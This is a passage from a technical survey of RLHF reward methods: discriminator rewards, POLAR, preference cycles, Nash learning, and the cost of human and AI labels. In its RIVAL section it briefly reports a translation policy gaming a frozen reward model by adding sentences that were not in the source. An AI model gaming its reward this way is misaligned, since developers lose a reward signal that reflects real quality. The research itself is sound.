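Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the policy gives it 20% of the time. A's score is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and B's is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so training favours A. Once the policy also gives A 80% of the time, both scores are zero and training no longer favours either.

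The formula also suggests why freezing the discriminator causes trouble. In the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β). With the frozen scores above and β at 1, the policy gives A exactly 80% of the time. With β at 0.5 it gives A 98% of the time, and with a smaller β practically always. The policy can overshoot in this way on any habit that is more common in the teacher than in the starting policy. Retraining the discriminator prevents this, because A starts to score below B as soon as the policy overuses A.

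However, a discriminator that trains only on the newest rollouts can lose its ability to detect faults that have temporarily disappeared. Ma and colleagues filled half of each training batch with comparisons from earlier steps, which raised the policies' average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to translating Chinese video subtitles into English, with GPT-4o's translations as references. They first tried a frozen reward model, which could distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the starting policy's with 99.5% accuracy, but the policy learned to earn high scores by adding sentences that weren't in the original. They then retrained the reward model between rounds on the policy's latest translations and some earlier ones. GPT-4o graded the policy's translations at 3.13 before training and at 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after the three rounds,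 compared with 3.46 for imitating the references.

Because of the decline in the third round, the researchers gave the reward model a second output, which predicts BLEU, for a separate test on news translation. Scores rose in every round of that test.

### POLAR: similarity to a model's behaviour

Most discriminators learn to recognise one teacher. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained one to judge whether any two texts come from the same source. Their model, POLAR, reads a prompt, a reference and a candidate, and returns one number. In its main training stage, one language model continues a text twice (A₁ and A₂), another continues it once (B), and POLAR minimises

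loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

where the first text in each pair of brackets is the reference. The loss teaches POLAR to score two texts by the same model as more alike than texts by different ones. The training data came from 184 models and checkpoints and needed no human labels.

On its own, this teaches POLAR nothing about quality, so a second stage uses human rankings of three answers. The best answer serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, POLAR compares each rollout with a stored reference answer.

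Dou and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by training InternLM3-8B with different versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The figures are averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the references | 56.4 |
| Conventional reward model, same human rankings | 59.7 |
| The same, with a reference answer | 60.8 |
| POLAR (the same, with the main training stage) | 63.2 |

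Giving the reward model a reference added one point, and learning to recognise sources added 2.4 points. With a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, the gains were 1.9 and 3.2 points. The comparison is unusually clean because the human rankings stayed the same throughout. It suggests that combining references with human judgements works better than using the judgements alone.

Imitating the references did not help here, although POLAR used them effectively. Imitation trains the policy to reproduce every word of a reference, including accidental choices. Ye and colleagues likewise found that their imitating policy scored lower than the discriminator-trained one, even though it shared more phrases with the teacher. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is still the usual approach when only the text is available, according to *SODA* (2026).

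### Can a policy surpass its references?

A pairwise judge can rate a rollout above its reference, but BLEU cannot, because an exact copy already gets the highest possible score. Gurung and Lapata's reward has the same limit. If the policy plans a better twist than the author's, the real chapter becomes harder to predict and the reward falls.

An ideal discriminator can even discourage improvement. Suppose people would love a kind of answer that the teacher gives 1% of the time and the policy gives 5% of the time. The discriminator scores that kind of answer log(0.01/0.05), or −1.6, so training makes it rarer. POLAR and PrefBERT are partial exceptions, because the human rankings or ratings they train on can lead them to reward qualities besides resemblance.

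The experiments mostly fit this limit. The best subtitle policy in *RIVAL* scored 3.68, while GPT-4o's translations scored 4.00, although GPT-4o was grading its own work. On news translation, the final policy scored higher than GPT-4o on BLEU in both directions (39.4 to 39.0 into Chinese). But BLEU measures closeness to the reference translations, so it can't show that a policy has surpassed them. On a quality measure that uses no reference, the policy was three points behind GPT-4o into Chinese and level with it into English. In Gurung and Lapata's early tests, people almost always preferred human-written chapters to the models'.

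Ye and colleagues' largest policy is the main apparent exception. GPT-4o scored it at 52.1 and its teacher at 51.7, on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own answers. The policy also led on the other three test sets, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. But its answers were 32% to 77% longer than the teacher's, and LLM judges tend to score longer answers higher. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths.

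Judges also disagree about how good such policies are. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 50.8 with GPT-4o as the judge. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model with the same method, three other judges scored it between 39.6 and 49.1 on the same kind of prompts. Those three judges didn't score the teacher, so their results don't settle whether a policy can outperform it.

A reward learned from human choices has no such limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on a reward of this kind, and those policies beat the human-written summaries in most comparisons.

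### When many different answers are good

A single reference is least informative when a prompt has many good answers. If the reference for "write a poem about the sea" is a rhymed poem about a shipwreck, an equally good unrhymed poem about fishing gets a low overlap score. GRPO then treats it as a below-average rollout.

Using many prompts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 60% of the references for such requests rhyme, and a rollout gets 1 if it matches its reference in this respect and 0 if not. Rhymed poems earn 0.6 on average and unrhymed ones 0.4, so the policy's best strategy is to rhyme every time, which makes its poems less varied. An ideal discriminator that keeps learning would instead lead the policy to rhyme 60% of the time, because rhymed poems lose their advantage once they are as common as in the references.

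More references per prompt also help. BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it appears in any of them, and Chang and colleagues trained a policy with five references that did better than most of the policies trained with one. Dou and colleagues expect several references to make POLAR's reward less variable on open-ended tasks, but note that good references are expensive.

A single reference has done less harm to creative writing than this argument suggests. On the creative tasks in WildBench, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on BLEU scored 66.7, and the policy trained on a reward model scored 67.2. With the top-ranked creative text as its reference, POLAR put the second-best above the third-best 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best conventional reward model. But both tests assess the quality of individual texts, so they can't show whether a policy has started to write the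 same kind of poem every time.

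## Can preferences be put on one scale?

A scalar reward model assumes that every output has a score and that the output with the higher score tends to win. A pairwise judge does not need this assumption. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Whether this matters for RLHF depends on how common such cycles are and on whether the training method can use them.

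### Degrees of consistency

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Choices vary between people and from day to day, so researchers state the condition in probabilities. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The usual conditions differ in how often people must then choose A over C:

| Condition | Rule for A against C | In this example |
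|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the other two figures | 70% or more |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5) | Exactly 78% |

A ranking requires only the weak condition. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop of outputs in which a majority prefers each one to the next and the last one to the first.

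### Three groups of raters

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, however much data it is fitted to.

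Rewarding the win rate against a fixed reference produces a winner, but a different one for each reference:

| Answer | Reward against A | Reward against B | Reward against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Comparing each output with a fixed reference also gives it a single number, so this method puts preferences on one scale just as a reward model does. If A is the reference, the reward doesn't depend on the judge's verdict between B and C. If all three answers are used as references, they tie again.

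A small change in the population breaks the tie. If the first group has 34% of the raters and the others 33% each, A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.013 points above B's and 0.027 above C's. A policy that only maximises the score then always answers A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. A penalty for drifting from the reference policy makes this less extreme. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, the best policy gives A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%. But NVIDIA dropped the penalty for Nemotron-Cascade, and GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so even a gap of 0.013 can produce a full-sized update.

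### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the goal of a high score with the goal of a policy that no other policy beats on average:

π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an output from π to an output from π′. The minimum picks the strongest opponent, and the maximum picks the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so if two copies of it play each other, neither can gain by switching to another policy. It wins at least half the time against any opponent. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) seek the same solution, which they call the minimax winner, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

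With three equal groups, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always answers A, its win rate is 50% when it also answers A (a tie), 33% when it answers B and 67% when it answers C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against an opponent that always answers B, always answers C or mixes the three. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers C. If the groups are 34%, 33% and 33%, the solution gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%, so a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly.

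Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a diverse population better than a single answer does. On average, though, it doesn't give raters their favourite answer more often. A third of raters get their favourite if the policy always gives A, and each rater gets theirs a third of the time if the policy mixes. The benefit of mixing is that no group always goes without its favourite. The policy would have to know who is asking to give more people their favourite.

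When a majority prefers one answer to each alternative, the Nash solution always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues prove that it chooses at random among several answers only when no such answer exists. If a single reward explains people's preferences, the Nash solution is the best policy for that reward, so in theory the approach loses nothing when preferences contain no cycles.

Swamy and colleagues also show that training can reward each output by its win rate against the policy's other outputs, as in the all-pairs schemes, so it doesn't need a second policy as the opponent. In the example, suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against this policy's outputs, C wins 62% of the time, A 50% and B 38%, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does.

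The policy can therefore cycle instead of converging, and Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average of all the policies during training, not for the last one. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm whose last policy converges when the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The algorithm trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy.

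Updating a scalar reward model can have a similar effect. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores depend on which outputs people compared. If the policy gives A 80% of the time, most comparisons between different answers involve A, and a reward model fitted to them also ranks C first. Some of the difference between the two approaches therefore comes from freezing the reward model instead of updating it as the policy changes.

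In simulated control tasks with cycles built into the preferences, Swamy and colleagues' method consistently found the minimax winner, while training with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. This shows that the method can handle cycles, but not that real preferences contain them.

### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two LLM judges compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% regardless of the quality gap, close to the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each pair.

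Position bias caused some of the cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of instructions when the answers swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where the order didn't change any verdict. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

More capable models tend to make more consistent choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models between capability and the chance of a cycle. Many cycles involve near-ties. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking.

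When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The rankings still depended on which model was used as the baseline. They ranked the models by win rate against each of the 20, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. On average, two lists agreed on 61% of the positions.

Such disagreement is weaker evidence against a single scale than it seems, because win rates can depend on the baseline even if every preference fits the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, a policy that always scored 2 points above the reference had a higher win rate (88%) than one that scored either level with it or 6 points above it (75%). Against a reference 6 points stronger, the first policy wins 2% of the time and the second 25%, so their ranking reverses even though the preferences contain no cycle. Sampling error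 can also reverse the ranking of models of similar quality.

Xu and colleagues' remedy still uses a single scale. They compare every pair of models and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which discards any remaining cycles. Comparing each model with many opponents still helped, raising the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4% after correcting for length.

### Cycles in human choices

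If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even if some answers are more popular than others. But one cycle among hundreds of answers may have little effect on training, especially if it involves only poor answers.

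Preference datasets seldom reveal cycles directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that people typically compare each response with another only once, whereas a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three responses. Even then, it may be an accident. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking but makes an independent error on each comparison with probability p. Then

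chance of repeating a choice = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

chance of a cycle among three answers = p(1 − p)

If a person repeats 68% of their choices, the implied error rate is 20%. Errors at that rate would produce cycles in 16% of triples even if the person's real preferences had none. That is about twice GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of 8.5%. Errors probably produce fewer cycles than this, because people make fewer errors when they compare the best answer with the worst.

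A proper test must therefore check whether there are more cycles than noise would produce. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. It used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties. Xing converted each win rate p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which under a Bradley–Terry model should equal the difference between the two models' scores. The part that no set of scores could reproduce was 4.2% of the total variation. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

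The effect is real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that a single scale loses 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. The loss in the three-group example is 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much. Xing approximates the loss in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats) as one eighth of the average squared deviation in log-odds. A loss of 0.0013 bits therefore implies a typical deviation of about 0.085, enough to turn an even split into 52 to 48.

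*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found a different failure. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict, presumably because people focus on the few details that differ between near-copies. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order. This could matter for RLHF because rollouts from one policy are also closely related, so a Bradley–Terry model may underestimate how strongly people prefer one to another. But underestimating the strength of a preference doesn't imply that preferences form a cycle.

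Some developers treat cycles as mistakes. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless raters, but it removes real disagreement if they come from groups with different tastes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some cycles in language models' choices to a similar cause, a mixture of several consistent rankings.

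### If only the order matters

Defenders of scalar scores can keep a single scale without the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best response unchanged, so the predicted probabilities needn't be accurate. The paper proposes a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict from each response alone whether it won its comparison, then uses the classifier's output as the reward.

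This defence works well for choosing the best of several responses. It is weaker for policy training, where the distances between rewards also affect the size of the updates. The defence also assumes that every response has a true score, so it addresses the objection that the formula has the wrong shape but not the objection about cycles. In the three-group example, every answer wins half its comparisons, and the classifier produces the same tie as Bradley–Terry.

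The usual methods can also miss an order that exists. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers and C the worst, but some differences are harder to notice than others. With one choice of numbers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, so there is no cycle. But B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks B first. The classifier would do the same. The Nash solution would always choose A, because A beats both other answers. A scalar model can pick the wrong winner here because the preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong version.

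### How large an effect would matter

A cyclic effect can make a scalar reward model rank two outputs wrongly when it is larger than the gap between their scores. An effect of 0.085 in log-odds can reverse a preference only when people would otherwise split at most about 52 to 48, so choosing the worse output does little harm. The three-group example has an effect of 0.69, enough to reverse a preference of up to two to one. If effects of that size were common among a policy's rollouts, a scalar reward would often reinforce the wrong rollout.

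The nearest thing to a direct test in training comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their preference model adds a second term to the difference between scores:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

The term c changes sign when A and B swap places, and it can represent a cycle. On RewardBench 2, which asks a model to choose among four responses, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.95, compared with 70.10 for a Bradley–Terry model. At 2 billion parameters, the scores were 57.63 and 55.93. Small design changes had effects of similar size. For example, removing one constraint raised a variant of the larger model from 70.67 to 71.25. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra term may have learned some ordinary differences in quality. The gain is therefore weak evidence of cycles.

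They then trained policies on their win rates against their own outputs, as estimated by the smaller preference models. The policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model won 40.9% of comparisons on Arena Hard, and the one trained with their full method won 46.8%. But the full method also changed the weights of the two terms during training. The published formula doubles the score difference in the first round and leaves out the cyclic term. In the third and last round, the cyclic term still has only 42% of its normal weight. Much of the 5.9-point gain may therefore come from changing the weights between rounds, or from the larger weight on ordinary scores.

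None of these experiments measures cycles among one policy's answers to the same prompt, which are the cycles that matter for training. The Arena figures average over many prompts, so cycles in opposite directions may cancel, and differences between prompts may create new ones. Measuring the cycles directly would require many people to judge all three pairs among three rollouts. With 100 votes per pair, the sum of the log-odds around the loop would have a standard error of about 0.35. That is precise enough to detect the three-group cycle, which sums to 2.1, but not a cycle with three deviations of 0.085, which sums to 0.26.

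## How much human data each method needs

Producing a reward takes some mix of human labels, reference answers and judge computation. Labels are the ratings or choices people make to train a judge, and judge computation is the work of evaluating rollouts. A developer can reuse labels and references across training runs, but has to repeat the judge computation in each one.

| Method | Human labels | References | Judge computation |
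|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Many | None | Low |
| Trained pairwise judge with a reference | Many | One or more per prompt | Moderate |
| Prompted judge with a reference | None for training | One or more per prompt | Moderate to high |
| Prompted judge across rollouts | None for training | None | High |
| Discriminator | None | One or more per prompt | Low, plus repeated retraining |
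| Word overlap, such as BLEU | None | One or more per prompt | Almost none |

### When a comparison tells more than a rating

If people compare two things by rating each in their heads and subtracting, a rating should contain more information than a choice. It can take many values instead of two, and anyone can turn two ratings into a choice by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people do compare this way and worked out when it is better to collect comparisons than ratings.

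For comparisons they used a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each item has a true quality w, and a person comparing A with B perceives the difference plus a random error. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_o, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((w(A) − w(B)) / σ_o)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is nearly the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which has a logistic curve instead of a normal one. A rating of A is simply w(A) plus an error with standard deviation σ_c.

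Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items. Shah and colleagues derived the average squared error of the best possible estimates in the worst case:

error from ratings = σ_c² · d/n

error from comparisons = between 0.0008κ · σ_o² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ_o² · d/n

κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to σ_o. Both errors fall at the same rate as n grows, so once there are enough labels for the formulas to apply, the better method depends on the noise and not on the budget. Comparisons are certain to have the lower error if 5σ_o²/κ² is less than σ_c². Even with κ at 0.25, ratings would have to be about nine times as noisy as comparisons to meet this condition. The bounds are loose, and for most realistic noise levels they don't show which method is better.

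Suppose two texts are almost equally good, and a developer can buy either one comparison or one rating of each text. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate a quantity, here the difference in quality. The comparison provides 2/(πσ_o²) and the two ratings together provide 1/(2σ_c²), so the comparison is better if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If people compared texts by subtracting one mental rating from the other, σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c, and the comparison would provide only 64% as much information. Comparisons are therefore worth buying when people perceive differences more precisely than they grade, or when comparing is much quicker.

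Both were true in most of Shah and colleagues' experiments. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers, had them either rate items or compare them, and then converted the ratings into choices. The table's figures come from a longer version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). The error is the share of choices that were wrong. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their error is the share of choices on which workers disagreed.

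| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
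| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was always faster, and it was more accurate or consistent in every task except judging taglines, the task closest to judging writing. The 44% disagreement rate is barely better than chance, since two workers choosing at random would disagree half the time.

The researchers also pooled responses from five workers at a time on three tasks with known answers. Comparisons gave a better ranking than ratings on all three tasks and better numerical estimates on two. Ratings gave slightly better estimates on the third, which was counting spelling mistakes. For RLHF, the ranking usually matters more than the numerical estimates.

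Shah and colleagues advise trying both ratings and choices on a few items with known answers and measuring the errors. RLHF developers rarely have known answers, but they can repeat some questions and check how often people answer the same way. This check may well favour choices, since annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* often had a consistent preference between responses they had rated equally.

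The number of labels a developer needs also depends on which pairs people compare. If people compare 16 answers only with their neighbours in a chain, an estimate of the gap between the first and the last combines the errors of 15 comparisons. If they compare each answer with one common reference, an estimate of the gap between any two answers combines the errors of only two. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that using a common reference is as efficient as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. The error grows with the square of the number of answers under both of these designs, and at least with the cube under a chain or a circle.

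### What noisy labels cost

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information if it always matches the true preference. If it matches with probability p, it carries

information = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A rater's choice that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information, and one that is right 65% of the time carries 0.07. A developer therefore needs about eight times as many of the noisier labels to get the same information. If 10,000 labels are enough for a task with clear answers, where raters are right 90% of the time, a task where they are right 65% of the time needs about 80,000.

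Correcting label errors by majority vote takes even more labels, because the verdict discards the margin of the vote. If votes are independent and each is 65% accurate, it takes 17 of them for the majority to be right 90% of the time. It is usually better to label new pairs and let the reward model average out the errors.

Typical preference labels fall between these two cases. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had an implied accuracy of about 80%, so each of their labels carries 0.28 bits. These losses of information affect a pairwise judge and a scalar reward model equally when both learn from the same choices.

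### Direct judges often need labels too

Comparing outputs directly does not by itself reduce the number of human labels needed. Xu and colleagues trained the Pairwise-RL judge on 261,760 human comparisons, more than several well-known scalar reward models were trained on. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, for example, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained scalar models on 92,000 comparisons of summaries and on two dialogue datasets of just over 40,000 comparisons each.

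| Judge | Outputs read at once | Human labels in its training for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-RL | Two | 261,760 comparisons |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, summaries | One | About 92,000 comparisons |
| Nemotron-Cascade | One | About 46,000 comparisons |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, each dialogue task | One | Over 40,000 comparisons |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | One | 6,766 compared pairs, plus ratings |
| Writing-RL | Two | None |
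| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, direct scoring | One | None |

Teams tend to use whatever labels they have, so these counts are not minimum requirements. But they show that the number of labels doesn't depend on whether the judge takes one output or two as input. The last two judges needed no new labels because they were general-purpose language models that the researchers only prompted. If training such a model used human feedback, its developer paid for that feedback.

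This saving depends on the strength of the judge. Lee and colleagues measured how often three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices between summaries. The largest agreed 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. When the two summaries swapped places, the smallest model picked the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't make a weak judge accurate. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters to find the best of four responses. The models picked the best response 17.3% of the time when they graded responses singly and 19.7% when they compared pairs, while random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

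The paper's own method uses no labels, references or strong judge. A small model reads a response and guesses the prompt, and the reward is the word overlap between the guessed prompt and the real one. This raised the success rate to 34.5%, but most of the gain came from tests with off-topic responses, where the method scored 59.6%. On factual accuracy, precise instructions and mathematics, it scored between 23% and 28%, close to chance.

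### Scoring directly or fitting a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a developer who has an LLM judge needs a reward model at all. They trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge for both. For one policy, the judge compared pairs of summaries in both orders, and a scalar reward model fitted to its averaged verdicts supplied the reward. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in its usual form. For the other, the judge scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers averaged the possible scores using the judge's probabilities:

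s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is 7.7. The scores were then rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes stale as the policy changes, since it learns from the starting policy's outputs.

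However, the judge compared pairs of summaries to produce the labels, while it scored summaries one at a time to produce the direct reward. It had severe position bias, so many of its averaged pairwise verdicts probably contained little information, and part of the gain may come from avoiding pairwise comparison. The result supports using a judge directly, but it isn't evidence for pairwise judgement.

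Later work supports the first of the two explanations. Xu and colleagues trained a pointwise model to reproduce their pairwise judge's verdicts, so that PPO's value network could learn without the reference. The resulting policies were worse, which they attribute to the pointwise model's errors. That model has to predict the verdict from each response alone, without the other response that the judge compares it with.

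AI labels can also replace human ones in training a reward model. When the largest PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, people were evenly split between the resulting policy's summaries and those of a policy trained on human labels. In helpful dialogue the split was 52% to 48% in favour of AI labels, within the margin of error. The reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices more accurately (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries), but this didn't produce better policies. Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few human ones and come with proofs that they can recover human preferences.

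### How much more data helps

More labels make reward models more accurate, but with diminishing returns. In *WorldPM* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained preference models on about 15 million examples from public forums. The models' error on new data fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced it by roughly the same proportion. Starting from such a model also improved results when the team trained further on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human preferences. Forum votes might therefore replace some paid labels, although the Nemotron-Cascade team got no benefit from starting with a model trained on 15 million preference pairs.

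A better reward model is useful only if it improves the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much M comparisons can improve it:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the rise in true quality over the starting policy, and σ is the spread of true quality among responses. K measures how far the policy may drift from the reference policy, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N random draws improves only with the square root of log N.

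If drift isn't the constraint, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by 11% when p is 1 and by 20% when p is 0.01. The formula also implies that a developer with few labels should keep the policy close to its starting point, since further drift can't add real quality. Noisy labels don't change the shape of the law, but they reduce the gain a developer can count on.

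In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, so the experiments don't show how human raters' errors would affect the curve.

The limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons, so a pairwise judge with no other information couldn't exceed it. But the theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so the comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared. A pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about what makes an answer good. This allows a prompted judge to work without new labels, and it also helps a scalar reward model that starts from the same language model.

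Developers can also generate preference data. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a small general-purpose model, reports that a shortage of high-quality preference data was limiting the model's pointwise training. The team added a stage with a pairwise reward model, which drew on comparisons between strong and weak models, and rewarded rollouts for beating a reference answer. The policy improved further. Generated pairs can also train a scalar reward model, and NVIDIA used them as some of the training data for Nemotron-Cascade's.

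### Costs in money

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, while a GPT-4 comparison with the summaries shown in both orders cost $0.06. The human figure is based on 304 words of reading at a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words and excludes the cost of training annotators. At $0.67 each, 46,000 comparisons would cost about $31,000, and the 261,760 used for the Pairwise-RL judge would cost about $175,000. At the same rate per word, comparing two 1,000-word essays would cost $4.40.

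Lei and colleagues spent $609 on references for Writing-RL, over 60% of it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Preparing the data also took 76 GPU hours. Each training run took 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost $54 in judge fees. The references and the first run's judging together cost $663, about the price of 150 human comparisons of 1,000-word essays.

Judging was cheap partly because Qwen-Plus was used instead of a more accurate model. Qwen-Plus matched people's choices on 75% of comparisons and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 82%, but Claude cost over twelve times as much per output token. A run had about 400 steps with 32 rollouts each, or about 12,800 judgements, at 0.4 cents per judgement.

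Judge fees grow with the size and number of runs. The first Nemotron-Cascade scored about 820,000 rollouts for one policy. At Writing-RL's price, comparing each rollout once with a reference would cost about $3,400, and comparing all pairs within groups of eight would cost about $12,000. The $31,000 for 46,000 human labels would therefore cover the judge fees for nine such runs with a reference, or two to three with all pairs. This comparison leaves out the cost of training and running the reward model, and a team with its own hardware could run an open judge without fees.

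A prompted judge is therefore usually cheapest for a few small runs on tasks that strong models already judge well. Model-written references can be the largest initial expense, and in Writing-RL they cost as much as the judging for 11 runs. But a developer pays for them only once, and using them requires fewer judgements than all-pairs schemes do. A scalar reward model becomes cheaper when a team trains many policies or very large ones, especially if suitable labels are already public. If a developer already has good texts to imitate, BLEU costs almost nothing.

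Collecting human labels is hard to avoid when strong models judge a task poorly or the developer wants to match the preferences of a particular group. A trained pairwise judge then needs the most resources, because it requires the labels and also takes more computation than a scalar model. Pooling labels from many people can reduce the number needed from each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that learns several basic reward functions from many people's choices and then finds the right mix for each user. In one test, it did this with 40 labels per user.

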